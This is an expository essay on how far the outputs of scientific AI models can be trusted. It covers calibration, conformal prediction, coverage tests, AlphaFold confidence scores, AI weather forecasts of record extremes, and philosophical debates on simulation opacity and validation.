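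Many models attach a probability to their output. A weather model, for example, may give a 90% chance of rain tomorrow. Developers call such a model calibrated if it rains on 90% of the days for which it gives 90%, on 40% of the days for which it gives 40%, and so on. In symbols, with Y = 1 for a rainy day and p̂ for the stated probability:

P(Y = 1 | p̂ = p) = p, for every p the model outputs

This is probability calibration, which differs from calibration against standards, which establishes how readings relate to true values. A thermometer that always reads 2 °C too high states no probabilities, but it can be well calibrated in the metrologist's sense if its user knows the offset and subtracts it.

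The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The analyst sorts forecasts into groups with similar stated probabilities, finds the gap in each group between the average stated probability and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (forecasts in group / all forecasts) × |observed frequency − stated probability|

Here are invented results for 1,000 days, 300 of them rainy:

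| Stated chance of rain | Days | Share of days with rain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 10% | 0 |
| 40% | 300 | 30% | 0.1 |
| 90% | 200 | 80% | 0.1 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.05.

A forecaster could give a 30% chance of rain every day without ever looking at the sky. If it rains on 30% of 1,000 days, all the forecasts fall into one group and the ECE is exactly 0. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. The weather model has a worse ECE but distinguishes wet days from dry ones.

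The Brier score, the average of (p̂ − Y)², accounts for both properties, and a lower score is better. The weather model scores 0.145 and the constant forecaster 0.21. Another weakness of the ECE is that it depends on how the forecasts are grouped. In a broad group, forecasts that are too high can cancel out others that are too low. Because a language model often outputs a guess when it lacks the answer, a low ECE on one set of questions is weak evidence that its ECE will be low on the next.

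### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen frequency, even if those probabilities are wrong. Bokulich and Parker describe data of this kind, in which an observer records an insect as one species but notes that it might be one of two others.

Suppose the ecologist has an underwater camera and a specialised predictor that gives a probability for each species of fish a photograph might show. She wants sets that contain the right species 90% of the time:

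1. She takes the trained model and changes nothing in it from then on.
2. She collects 99 photographs that played no part in the training and has experts name the fish in each.
3. For each photograph she calculates a score, 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct species. A high score means that the model did badly.
4. She sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as her threshold. Suppose it is 0.8.
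5. For a new photograph, she lists every species whose score would be 0.8 or less, which means every species with a probability of at least 0.2.

If the model gives a new photograph 0.55 for trout, 0.30 for char, 0.10 for perch and 0.05 for whitefish, the set is trout and char. In general, with n calibration cases and a tolerated failure rate α, the threshold is the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee is:

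P(the set contains the true answer) ≥ 1 − α

The proof assumes only that the photographs are exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of the 99 old photographs and the new one is as probable as any other. Random draws from one large collection satisfy this assumption. The new photograph's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. (Ties can only raise this chance.) The result holds regardless of how the model works or how good it is, though a bad model's sets may be so large that they list half the fish in the lake.

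If the ecologist moves the camera to another lake, the photographs may no longer be exchangeable, in which case the guarantee does not hold. Even in the same lake, the 90% is an average over photographs and over the possible choices of 99 calibration cases. For any one choice, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points.

The average over photographs can hide much more. Suppose 90% of the photographs come from clear water and 10% from murky water, and that the sets contain the right species in 95% of the clear ones but only 45% of the murky ones:

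0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 85.5% + 4.5% = 90%

The guarantee holds exactly, yet in murky water more than half the sets are wrong. If the trout retreat to murky water as the lake warms, the ecologist will most need the photographs taken there. She could calculate a separate threshold for murky water, but only about ten of her 99 calibration photographs would count towards it. With fewer than nine, the formula gives a rank beyond the end of the list, and the set must include every species to keep the guarantee. She would also have to suspect in advance that murkiness affects the error rate.

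### Prediction-powered inference

Scientists often need an overall proportion rather than a correct label for each photograph. The ecologist, for example, may just want to know what share of the fish her camera records are trout. She has 10,000 photographs, and the model labels 30% of them as trout. If she treated these labels as correct, she would report a 95% interval of 29.1% to 30.9%. This interval is narrow because the sample is large, but it ignores any systematic error in the model.

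Prediction-powered inference uses a small number of expert labels to correct that error. The ecologist draws 500 more photographs at random from the same source and has experts label them:

| | Experts: trout | Experts: other fish | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: trout | 120 | 35 | 155 |
| Model: other fish | 10 | 335 | 345 |
| Total | 130 | 370 | 500 |

On these photographs the model's share of trout is 155/500, or 31%, while the experts' is 130/500, or 26%. The model is therefore about 5 percentage points too high, and she subtracts this from its result on the large set:

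corrected estimate = 30% − (31% − 26%) = 25%

The chemist did much the same when she subtracted 1.2 from her readings. The ecologist's correction has its own uncertainty, and since the two sets of photographs are independent, the ecologist can use the formula from the uncertainty budget.

The first component is the random error of the model's share in the large set. For a share p among N cases, the squared standard error is p(1 − p)/N, which here is 0.30 × 0.70 / 10,000 = 0.000021.

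The second is the random error of the correction. For each of the 500 photographs, let d be the model's label minus the experts' label, with 1 for trout and 0 for other fish. Then d is +1 in 35 cases, −1 in 10 and 0 in the remaining 455. Its average is 25/500 = 0.05, which is the correction, and the average of its square is 45/500 = 0.09. Its variance is therefore 0.09 − 0.05² = 0.0875, and dividing by 500 gives 0.000175. Together:

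standard error = √(0.000021 + 0.000175) = √0.000196 = 0.014

The corrected estimate is 25%, with a standard error of 0.014 and a 95% interval of about 22.3% to 27.7%. With only the experts' 500 labels, the ecologist would have got 26% with a standard error of 0.020. She would have needed about 980 expert labels to reduce that error to 0.014. The uncorrected estimate of 30% lies outside the 95% intervals for both the corrected and the expert-only estimates.

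The gain depends on how good the model is. If its labels were little better than guesses, d would vary more than the experts' labels do, and adding the model would make the estimate worse. The method also assumes that the 500 photographs are a random sample. If the experts had chosen the clearest ones, the correction would be right only for clear photographs. The experts' labels serve as the standard, so any mistake they all make carries over into the estimate. The 25% applies to the whole collection and does not make the model's label on any single photograph more trustworthy.

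### Are learned intervals too narrow?

Physicists and astronomers have tested intervals from AI models more thoroughly than most. They can often simulate the data a telescope would record if some property of the universe had a given value, but can't write down a formula for the probability of the data for that value. In simulation-based inference, they train a neural network on many values of the property, each paired with data simulated from it. Given new data, the network outputs a posterior, which is a probability distribution over the property's possible values. A scientist can read off an interval that contains, say, 68% of that probability.

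Once trained, many of these networks handle new data quickly, so their makers can test them on thousands of simulated cases. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) ranks this as the most important advantage of such methods over those that need heavy computation for every observation. In a coverage test, scientists draw a true value, simulate data from it, and check whether the network's 68% interval contains that value. Over many repetitions, the interval should contain the true value 68% of the time. Another version uses ranks, much like conformal prediction. *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) explains that if someone mixes the true value with random draws from a perfectly trained network's posterior, nobody can pick it out more often than by chance.

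Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) found in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* that every algorithm they benchmarked, including some older methods without neural networks, could produce overconfident posteriors. Combining several networks made the posteriors more reliable.

More recent tests have gone better, though not uniformly. *Merlin* (2026), a system for analysing galaxy surveys, had excellent coverage for all the parameters tested on 1,000 simulations. In *Neural Posterior Estimation for Tomographic Weak Lensing Mass Mapping* (2026), which maps mass from the way it bends light, the intervals were slightly too wide, which is generally safer than too narrow. *Simulation based inference of the ionization history* (2025) found slight overconfidence in all three parameters when the network was trained on an emulator, a fast imitation of the full simulation.

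Conventional statistics is not always safer. *Reliable Parameter Inference for the Epoch of Reionization* (2025) compared a learned method with a conventional one, which assumes the data follow a bell curve, on 500 simulated observations of the early universe. The conventional posteriors were clearly overconfident or biased, while the learned ones came close to ideal coverage.

These coverage figures are averages over many possible true values, but the real universe has only one. In *Coverage is not enough*, Alokda, Porciani and Eggemeier (2026) trained networks to estimate a number that describes how far the early universe departed from a simple random pattern. This number ranged from −300 to 300 in the training simulations, and the networks passed the standard coverage tests. The researchers then ran the networks on 1,000 simulations in which the true value was always 0. The networks' 68%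 intervals contained the true value in only 58% to 62% of cases, depending on which summary of the data the network received. The intervals from a conventional method contained it in 70% to 73% of cases.

With 1,000 simulations, chance would shift such a figure by about 1.5 percentage points, so it does not explain the shortfall. But even a perfect posterior need not give exactly 68% coverage at one fixed parameter value, so Alokda and colleagues use the figures only to compare methods. The comparison still suggests that the learned intervals were too narrow near the centre.

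The networks also had the opposite fault, giving posteriors that were usually wider than they should have been. When the researchers combined two summaries of how matter clusters, the conventional method gave a tighter result than either summary alone in 84% of the simulations, but the network did so in only 7%. The standard tests had not revealed this problem.

Like the ECE, coverage tests can give a perfect score to a constant forecaster. *Neural Posterior Estimation for Cataloging Astronomical Images* (2025) points out that a network could ignore the data, always return the distribution of values that scientists assumed at the start, and still get perfect coverage. A useful test therefore has to reward narrow intervals as well as correct coverage.

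In a particle physics competition described in *Fair Universe Higgs Uncertainty Challenge* (Chakkappai, Bhimji and colleagues, 2025), entrants had to estimate the strength of a Higgs boson signal and give a 68.27% interval. The organisers distorted the test data in six ways, by amounts the entrants didn't know. Three distortions changed measured quantities such as the energies of particles, and the other three changed the amount of background. Entrants scored higher for narrow intervals and lower if their intervals contained the true value too rarely or too often.

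According to *Higgs Signal Strength Estimation with Machine Learning under Systematic Uncertainties* (2025), the two winning entries reached coverages of 66.8% and 67.0%, with average interval widths of 0.46 and 0.50. The paper's own method reached 67.0% in a slightly different test, but its intervals were wider, averaging 0.63, a difference that coverage alone would not show.

The competition shows that learned methods can handle systematic error when people have listed its sources, as in an uncertainty budget. The entrants knew the six kinds of distortion and had software to reproduce them, but nobody can supply a complete list for real stars. *Neural Simulation-based Inference with Hierarchical Priors for Detached Eclipsing Binaries* (2026) tested a network for pairs of stars that pass in front of each other. On 4,999 simulated pairs, the network was well calibrated overall, though it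 slightly understated the uncertainty of one parameter. According to the paper, errors on real pairs are more likely to come from problems in the data or from differences between the simulated stars and real ones. A coverage test on simulated pairs cannot detect either.

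## Reliability outside the tested range

A device's tested range is the set of conditions in which someone has measured its errors. The chemist checked her thermometer only in ice and in steam. Now she wants to use it in an oil bath at about 150 °C, which is outside that range, and she has to decide whether her conversion formula still holds there.

Someone using a mercury thermometer outside its tested range has more to go on than two earlier readings. She knows that mercury expands as it gets hotter and that nothing special happens to it at 100 °C. She also knows that the thermometer must fail where mercury freezes, at about −39 °C, and where it boils, at about 357 °C. Regnault's measurements showed that the expansion of the glass starts to distort the scale well below the boiling point. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, calls such devices physically mediated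 instruments because they exploit law-like causal processes in the world. Knowing the process lets a user work out what should happen beyond the tested range, which gives her a stronger basis for her expectations than knowing only that the process is stable.

A trained model runs on chips that are just as stable, but they would run equally well with a useless network. Only the patterns in its training data connect a protein predictor to real proteins. Its user therefore has to assume that a new protein resembles the old ones in the ways that matter. The formula for a model's average error makes the assumption visible:

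average error in use = Σ (share of cases of each kind × average error on that kind)

If murky photographs make up a tenth of an ecologist's test set but half of the photographs she takes later, she can recalculate the model's average error by weighting its error on murky and clear photographs by their new shares. But if the test set has no photographs taken under ice, she can't include them in the calculation, however well the model scored on the rest, because she hasn't measured its error on them.

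### Equal scores, different models

Suppose two developers each train a fish classifier on the ecologist's photographs, and both classifiers get 95% of the test photographs right. The first relies on the spots on a trout's side, while the second relies mostly on gravel, because the trout in this lake happen to stay over a gravel bed. The test photographs come from the same lake and contain the same coincidence, so the test can't show which classifier relies on gravel. In a lake where perch live over gravel, the second classifier will mislabel the perch as trout.

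Machine-learning researchers use the term "underspecification" when the training data and test score don't determine which of many possible models a developer gets. Duede, drawing on work by Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, explains that training often yields many models with equally good scores. People tend to treat these models as interchangeable, although they can behave very differently in use. Anyone who could see that a classifier relied on gravel would reject it, but large networks are usually too opaque for people to see what they rely on. Comparing several trained networks helps only if at least one of them doesn't rely on gravel.

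Duede adds that real-world data often have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. On a bell curve, a value more than 4 standard deviations above the average is about 700 times rarer than one more than 2 above it. Compare a simple heavy-tailed law:

P(X > x) = 1/x², for x ≥ 1

Here a value above 4 is only four times rarer than a value above 2, and the variance is infinite.

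Heavy tails make most test scores too optimistic. Imagine a model whose error is 1 unit in 999 cases out of 1,000 and 1,000 units in the remaining case. Its true average error is about 2. A test set of 500 cases has a 61% chance of containing no large error at all, and the developer will then report an average error of 1. The other test sets give averages of 3 or more, but a developer who gets one of those is likely to go back and improve the model until it passes. (Rare but serious errors also trouble reliabilism, the view that a reliable process can justify a belief even if nobody can follow the process.)

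### AlphaFold's confidence score

Laboratories had determined about 170,000 protein structures by 2020, and AlphaFold has since predicted more than 200 million, according to *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*. Philosophers dispute whether untested predictions count as knowledge, but most scientists who use them take them at face value. In drug discovery, for example, researchers test the molecules they eventually select but not the predicted protein structures they started from. The researchers therefore depend heavily on the confidence score that AlphaFold gives each amino acid.

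The score is called pLDDT, for predicted local distance difference test. The test itself requires an experimental structure. A scientist takes one amino acid, lists its distances to its neighbours within 15 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and checks how many of these distances the model got right at four levels of tolerance:

lDDT = ¼ × (% within 0.5 Å + % within 1 Å + % within 2 Å + % within 4 Å)

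If an amino acid has 20 such neighbours and the model gets 12, 16, 18 and 20 of the distances right at the four levels, the score is (60 + 80 + 90 + 100)/4 = 82.5.

A new protein has no experimental structure to compare the prediction with, so part of the network estimates what the score would be. Rathkopf (2025) explains in a footnote to *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science* that AlphaFold's developers trained this part on experimentally known structures. (His main text describes pLDDT as agreement between repeated samples, which is not how AlphaFold calculates it.) pLDDT is therefore a prediction of how accurate the predicted structure is, and it has its own tested range. A pLDDT of 90 does not mean a 90% chance that the shape is right.

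The pLDDT score is also local. If a protein has two compact halves joined by a hinge, and AlphaFold gets each half right but sets the hinge at the wrong angle, almost all the short distances are still correct. The pLDDT can then be high nearly everywhere and still be accurate, even though the predicted shape is wrong for a chemist who wants to fit a drug between the halves. AlphaFold provides a separate estimate of error for the relative position of distant parts, but users have to remember to check it.

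In 2023, Terwilliger and colleagues, whom *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* cites as sceptics, compared AlphaFold 2's predictions directly with crystallographic maps, which show where the electrons in a protein crystal are. Many predictions matched the maps remarkably well. But some predictions with very high confidence were distorted overall or had whole sections at the wrong angle, and others had local errors in the protein's backbone or side chains. They recommended treating the predictions as exceptionally useful hypotheses. Part of the trouble is that a protein can change shape when it binds another molecule, and AlphaFold 2 did not account for such molecules.

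### Weather beyond the record

Weather models allow a sharper test, because the weather keeps breaking records. A physics-based model calculates how air, heat and moisture will move, using equations that still apply on record-breaking days. An AI weather model learns from data on past weather, usually ERA5, a reconstruction of the atmosphere over recent decades that combines observations with a physics-based model. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces ERA5 and also runs the leading physics-based forecasts.

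In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. They defined a record as a temperature above or below, or a wind speed above, every ERA5 value from 1979 to 2017 for the same patch of land and calendar month. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020, though a single heatwave can account for many neighbouring records. The AI models mostly had smaller errors over the whole year, but HRES did better on the records at almost every lead time. The AI models' errors on records grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was exceeded. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI forecasts have an implicit cap near the most extreme value in the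 training data. They expected AI models that forecast probabilities to have similar trouble.

That expectation has not held up well, at least for heat, and the evidence for a cap is weaker than it looks. The three AI models give a single number for each place and time. Because their developers trained them to keep the average error small, that number is close to the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose these outcomes follow a bell curve with an average of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the record is 40 °C. The ideal single forecast is 38 °C. The temperature will pass 40 °C about 16% of the time, and in those cases it will average about 41 °C, so the ideal forecast will be about 3 degrees too low on average. When the temperature passes 42 °C, the ideal forecast will be nearly 5 degrees too low on average. Even an ideal forecast therefore has larger errors when the temperature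 exceeds the record by more, so finding such errors in the AI models does not prove that their forecasts are capped.

However, this does not explain why HRES did better. A single physics-based run drawn at random from the same bell curve would also average 38 on the record days, and its scatter would make its typical error even larger. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert and colleagues, 2026), which Zhang also co-authored, offers a partial explanation for HRES's advantage. HRES forecasts extremes more often than the AI models do, so it misses fewer records but raises more false alarms. It tended to win when the researchers scored only the cases where a record fell, which leaves out false alarms, while the AI models generally won on scores that count them. Those scores are not neutral either, since one of them penalises a false alarm three times as heavily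 as a miss of the same size. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) recalibrated all the forecasts in the same way before scoring them, and found GraphCast and FuXi the most informative about extremes in most settings.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, avoided single-number forecasts. They tested ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. Their test covered heat over land in 2022, with two AI ensembles, WeatherGen (the operational version of a model called GenCast) and WeatherNext 2, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble:

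| Ensemble | Heat records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for records, 3 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | (baseline) |
| Physics-based, with statistical correction | 9–16% | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% |

These results depend on what counts as the true weather. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's operational analysis, its best estimate of the atmosphere at the start of each forecast. That analysis contains 795,818 record-breaking cases for 2022 and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 are in both. Against ERA5, the two AI ensembles lost much of their lead. The researchers therefore compared the forecasts with measurements from 5,778 weather stations. The AI ensembles still did better there, with 50–52% of records hotter than every AI forecast, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble.

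In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) tested more extreme events by raising the threshold above the old record in steps, measured in units of the normal year-to-year variation of each place's monthly extremes. For heat forecast two days ahead, four AI ensembles beat the physics-based one by 18–34% at the record and by 55–62% two units beyond it, on a score that combines how likely and how severe an extreme is.

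This is only weak evidence of good extrapolation. Just 28 cases of heat that extreme occurred in the whole year, and the physics-based ensemble had forecast such heat about eight times too often, so much of the AI models' lead came from raising fewer false alarms. In the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18% worse than the physics-based ones. However, scoring only those cases favours a forecaster that exaggerates, as it did with HRES, and 28 cases are too few to support a firm conclusion. Van Velthoven and colleagues also warn that part of the AI lead may come from using ERA5 to define the records, because the AI models learned from that data. For wind, the AI models' results were mixed even at the old record.

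A local record may still fall within the range of a model's training data. A temperature that is new for London may be ordinary in Madrid, and the model has learned from both. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, possibly because the storm resembled earlier ones elsewhere. They also cite an experiment in which Sun and colleagues (2025) removed the strongest hurricanes from the training data of the AI model FourCastNet and retrained it. The new version was about as accurate as the original on global weather but could not forecast the most intense storms accurately. When Sun and colleagues removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model kept some skill there, apparently because it had seen strong storms in other basins. This is an example of underspecification in a real system, since the usual scores would not have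 distinguished the versions.

AI models have trouble predicting storm intensity even when their training data includes strong storms. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, scored forecasts of the paths of 41 tropical cyclones in 2025. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, beat the physics-based ensemble on about 90% of them. But it tended to underestimate the cyclones' strongest winds, while the ensemble stayed closer to the reference. ERA5 itself understates cyclones' peak winds, and further training on ECMWF's operational analysis had not removed the bias.

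### Constraints and screening

Rathkopf argues that people can manage such errors. His subject is generative models, which output complex structures such as molecules or weather maps and sometimes produce plausible fabrications, known as hallucinations. He calls an error a *corrosive hallucination* if it meets two conditions:

1. It is disruptive, which means that it changes what scientists conclude and is not a deliberate simplification like a frictionless plane.
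2. It resists anticipation, which means that nobody has a method for finding out when such errors are more likely.

People can correct for an error they anticipate, even a large one, or avoid the cases where it occurs. Rathkopf thinks two safeguards make this possible: constraining the model with theory during training, and screening its outputs for low confidence. He illustrates both with AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, and with GenCast.

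The constraints do less than Rathkopf suggests. He describes training penalties for AlphaFold structures in which atoms overlap or bonds have impossible lengths. AlphaFold 2 had such penalties, but AlphaFold 3's developers dropped them when they adopted a new design. Such penalties also rule out only physically impossible shapes, so they would not catch a hinge at the wrong angle. Rathkopf says that GenCast's training penalised violations of physical laws, but the paper he cites for this dates from 2021, three years before GenCast. Physics does enter GenCast's training indirectly, through ERA5.

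Screening predictions by confidence is the stronger safeguard. Some stretches of protein have no fixed shape, and the developers of AlphaFold 3 warned that it "may invent plausible-looking structure even in unstructured regions". They reduced the problem by also training it on another model's outputs. It now usually gives such regions low confidence and shows them as loose strands, so biologists know not to interpret them. The confident errors that Terwilliger and colleagues found are harder to screen out, and they remain corrosive by Rathkopf's own definition until somebody can say which confident predictions are likely to be wrong.

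For GenCast, the warning sign is scatter. If its forecasts for the same day differ widely, a forecaster should be cautious. The usual check is the spread–skill ratio:

spread–skill ratio = spread of the ensemble / error of its average

In GenCast's published evaluation, this ratio stayed close to 1, so the scatter was about the right size on average. But scatter cannot reveal an error that all the forecasts share. In the test by Wessel and colleagues, 11–21% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in WeatherGen's ensemble. Even a perfect ensemble would miss some records, because researchers select them for being unusually high.

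Rathkopf grants that screening is fallible, but says what matters is that confidence scores correlate with accuracy across a wide range of cases. That is a good reason to trust the scores in similar cases, but this correlation is again a track record, and it raises the same question about new kinds of cases.

### Physical devices fail too

Physical instruments, like trained models, can fail outside their tested range. A thermometer filled with water would work tolerably from 10 to 100 °C but go wrong near freezing, because water expands again as it cools below 4 °C. A user could not have predicted this from its behaviour at higher temperatures. Laws of nature have limits too. Newton's law of gravity worked very well for most of the solar system, but it left a small part of the motion of Mercury's orbit unexplained until Einstein replaced the law with general relativity.

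In *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, Boge argues that even manufacturers typically know only up to a point how an instrument works in detail, and rely on rules of thumb and practical experience for the rest. The uncertainty grows when parts from several makers have to work together. He sees the opacity of AI as partly continuous with this. The weather results also support the objection, since the physics-based ensemble missed more heat records than the AI models did. Its equations hold at any temperature, but such a model also uses approximations for processes too small for its grid, and those can fail.

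Physical instruments can fail without warning outside their tested range, as the objection says, but when people have a theory, they can often use it to predict where failures are likely. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that do not attract each other. Both assumptions become less accurate as a gas gets denser and colder, so an engineer can predict when the law will fail and estimate by how much. Nobody can yet extract a comparable list of assumptions from AlphaFold or GenCast.

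Without a theory of how it behaves outside the tested range, a physical instrument has less of an advantage over an AI model. Regnault could not calculate how different kinds of glass would behave at 350 °C, so he measured it. Developers of AI models can do something similar by withholding a whole class of cases from training, as Sun and colleagues did with strong storms, and then testing the model on that class. Developers of a protein predictor could withhold an entire family of proteins. Each experiment requires retraining the model, and it measures the error only for the kind of novelty its developers thought to withhold.

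## Trust in simulations that nobody can follow step by step

People know the equations behind a physics-based weather model, but they can't follow the calculation step by step. A modern supercomputer does a quadrillion (10¹⁵) arithmetic operations in a second or less. A person who checked one operation per second would need more than 30 million years to check them all. Scientists have relied on calculations like this since just after the Second World War, when meteorologists and nuclear physicists began to run simulations. If their reasons for trusting a simulation also hold for a trained network, people can trust the network without understanding how it works.

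### Epistemic opacity

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all its "epistemically relevant elements", meaning everything that bears on whether the result is right. The process is essentially opaque to her if, given the kind of being she is, she could never know them all. A chemist who doesn't know how her digital thermometer works could learn by studying electronics, but no amount of study would let her check the quadrillion operations in a simulation.

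Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, point out that a researcher may be unable to follow a simulation step by step for two different reasons. The computer may discard the steps as it runs, or it may keep a complete record that she couldn't check in a human lifetime.

Humphreys concludes that science needs a "new non-anthropocentric epistemology". Theories of knowledge have nearly always been about what humans can see, remember and prove. He says that computers are now the better authority in a growing number of fields, and that people have to judge methods that exceed their own abilities.

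He was replying to Frigg and Reiss, two critics of his earlier work. In *The Philosophy of Simulation*, they had argued that simulations raise hardly any new philosophical problems. In their view, anyone who doubts a simulation is asking one of two old questions. The first is whether the computed solution is close enough to the true solution of the equations, which is a mathematical question. The second is whether the equations describe the real system well enough, which comes up just as much for a model worked out with pencil and paper.

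Their example is a pendulum with a hinge in its arm. When the hinge is locked, a formula gives the pendulum's position at any time. If the hinge is free, people have to compute the motion numerically, but the symbols for angle and position still mean the same things. Humphreys answers that the opacity would disappear if a mathematician found a formula for the hinged pendulum, so the computation does change how people get from the model to the world.

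Frigg and Reiss are right that the two questions are old. But a sceptic can settle the mathematical question for a pencil-and-paper derivation by going through the steps, while for a simulation she needs some other method. Frigg and Reiss also concede that when a simulation disagrees with the data, the fault may lie in the equations or in the calculation, and that when it agrees, errors in the two may have cancelled out.

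### Three kinds of transparency

Opacity is easier to deal with once it is clear what exactly people cannot see. The philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency, and a system can have one without the others:

| Kind of transparency | What people know | Physics-based weather model | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | The algorithm that the whole system carries out | Mostly known | The training method is known, but not the rule the network has learned |
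| Structural | How the code realises the algorithm | Difficult, because many people wrote the code over many years | Often easier, because the core code is short |
| Run | What happened on this machine with these data | Partly recorded | Partly recorded |

A bad observation or a faulty chip can spoil one forecast without affecting the next. Only knowing what happened in that particular run would reveal the error, so reading the code more carefully would not help.

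The table also shows why "black box" is a misleading name for both systems. A meteorologist can explain what her model is supposed to compute, even if no single person knows all the code. A developer can read every line of a network's code and every one of its weights (the numbers that training has adjusted) and still not know what makes it label a fish as a trout. Humphreys had already allowed for this in his 2004 book. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Extending Ourselves*, a review of that book, he counted a process as opaque when it is too fast for people to follow, but also when no explicit algorithm links inputs to outputs. (Duede uses the opacity of trained networks to argue against the instrument view.)

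### Verification and validation

Modellers verify a simulation by checking whether the computer has solved the equations correctly, and validate it by checking whether the equations are good enough for the purpose.

Suppose the chemist wants to simulate how her beaker cools. It starts at 80 °C in a room at 20 °C, and she assumes that it loses heat in proportion to the difference:

change in temperature per minute = −0.1 × (temperature − 20)

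The computer moves forward in small time steps and treats the rate of cooling as constant during each one. For the temperature after ten minutes it gives:

| Time step | Computed temperature | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 40.92 °C | 1.15 °C |
| 30 seconds | 41.51 °C | 0.56 °C |
| 15 seconds | 41.79 °C | 0.28 °C |

This equation has an exact solution, 20 + 60 × e⁻¹ = 42.07 °C, so she can calculate the errors. They halve when the time step halves, as they should for this method.

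Most simulations exist because nobody has an exact solution, but the chemist could have checked the result without one. The computed temperature rises by 0.59 and then by 0.28, about half as much. If the changes keep halving, the remaining ones will be about 0.14, 0.07 and so on, which add up to 0.28, and the temperature will settle at about 42.07 °C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) says that this kind of check, in which modellers refine the grid and see whether and how fast the output converges, is probably the most important indirect technique of verification.

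None of this shows that the real beaker will be at 42 °C. An open beaker of hot liquid also cools by evaporation, which her equation leaves out. To validate the model, she has to put a thermometer in the beaker.

Modellers also have to verify that the code carries out the intended algorithm, and spot checks are of limited use for this. A program with only 27 independent yes-or-no branches has 2²⁷, or about 134 million, possible paths, and testing them all would take far too long. The philosophers John Symons and Jack Horner argue that software errors, unlike many measurement errors, are not spread randomly. Modellers can therefore infer little about the untested paths from a sample of tested ones.

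The philosopher Eric Winsberg doubts that verification and validation can be kept apart. The equations in a simulation are usually a compromise between what modellers believe about the world and what a computer can handle. Sometimes modellers choose equations to cancel an error that the time steps or the grid will introduce, and then it is unclear how useful a correct solution of those equations would be. Frigg and Reiss accept that modellers often test the equations and the computed solution together, but insist that verification and validation remain different questions. Someone who wants to use the simulation where there are no data needs to know whether it worked because the equations and the solution were both right or because their errors offset each other.

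### Adequacy for a purpose

In 1994 Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues argued that nobody can validate a model of a natural system in the strict sense of showing that it is true. A geometry proof is a closed system because everything that matters to it is stated, but natural systems are open. With groundwater, for example, nobody knows exactly what rock lies between the boreholes, outside influences that the modellers left out can affect the water, and the measurements depend on assumptions of their own. Several different models can therefore match the same observations, so agreement with data can support a model to some degree but can't prove it. Oreskes and her colleagues also objected to the word "validation" because validity is a property of logical arguments and the term may make people overconfident.

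The philosopher Wendy Parker answers that scientists should test whether a climate model is adequate for a stated purpose, such as predicting the change in global average temperature over fifty years to within half a degree. There is little point in testing whether the model is true, because every climate model is false in many details. The chemist's cooling equation may be adequate for deciding when she can pick up the beaker but not for timing a reaction. Similarly, a predicted protein structure with its hinge at the wrong angle can be adequate for recognising which family the protein belongs to but not for fitting a drug between its halves.

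This makes validation possible in principle, but the openness that worried Oreskes remains. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100 against observations. Someone has to argue that a model's success on past climate is evidence that it is adequate for that forecast, and this is especially difficult if modellers used the past climate to build the model.

### May tuning data also confirm a model?

Clouds are much smaller than the grid cells of a global climate model, so modellers represent them with simplified formulas. These formulas contain parameters that cannot be derived exactly from physics. Modellers tune them until the model reproduces certain observations, such as the balance between the sunlight the Earth absorbs and the heat it gives off.

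A toy model shows the danger. Let G be the heating from greenhouse gases, A the cooling from aerosols (fine particles that reflect sunlight), both in watts per square metre, and s the strength of the temperature's response:

warming = s × (G − A)

Suppose G is 3 and the observed warming is 1 °C. Here are two ways to tune the model, with a forecast for a future in which G has doubled and the aerosols are gone:

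| | s | A | Warming so far | Future warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tuning | 0.5 | 1 | 1 °C | 3 °C |
| Second tuning | 1.0 | 2 | 1 °C | 6 °C |

Both versions match the past perfectly, but at least one does so because an error in s offsets an error in A. Once the aerosols are gone, the errors no longer offset each other.

Many scientists hold that data used to tune a model cannot count as evidence for it, because the modellers made sure the model would match those data. Thorsten Mauritsen and Erich Roeckner, for instance, reported in 2020 that they had tuned the clouds in a Max Planck Institute climate model to match the warming since the nineteenth century. On this view, the model's agreement with that warming is not independent evidence of its quality.

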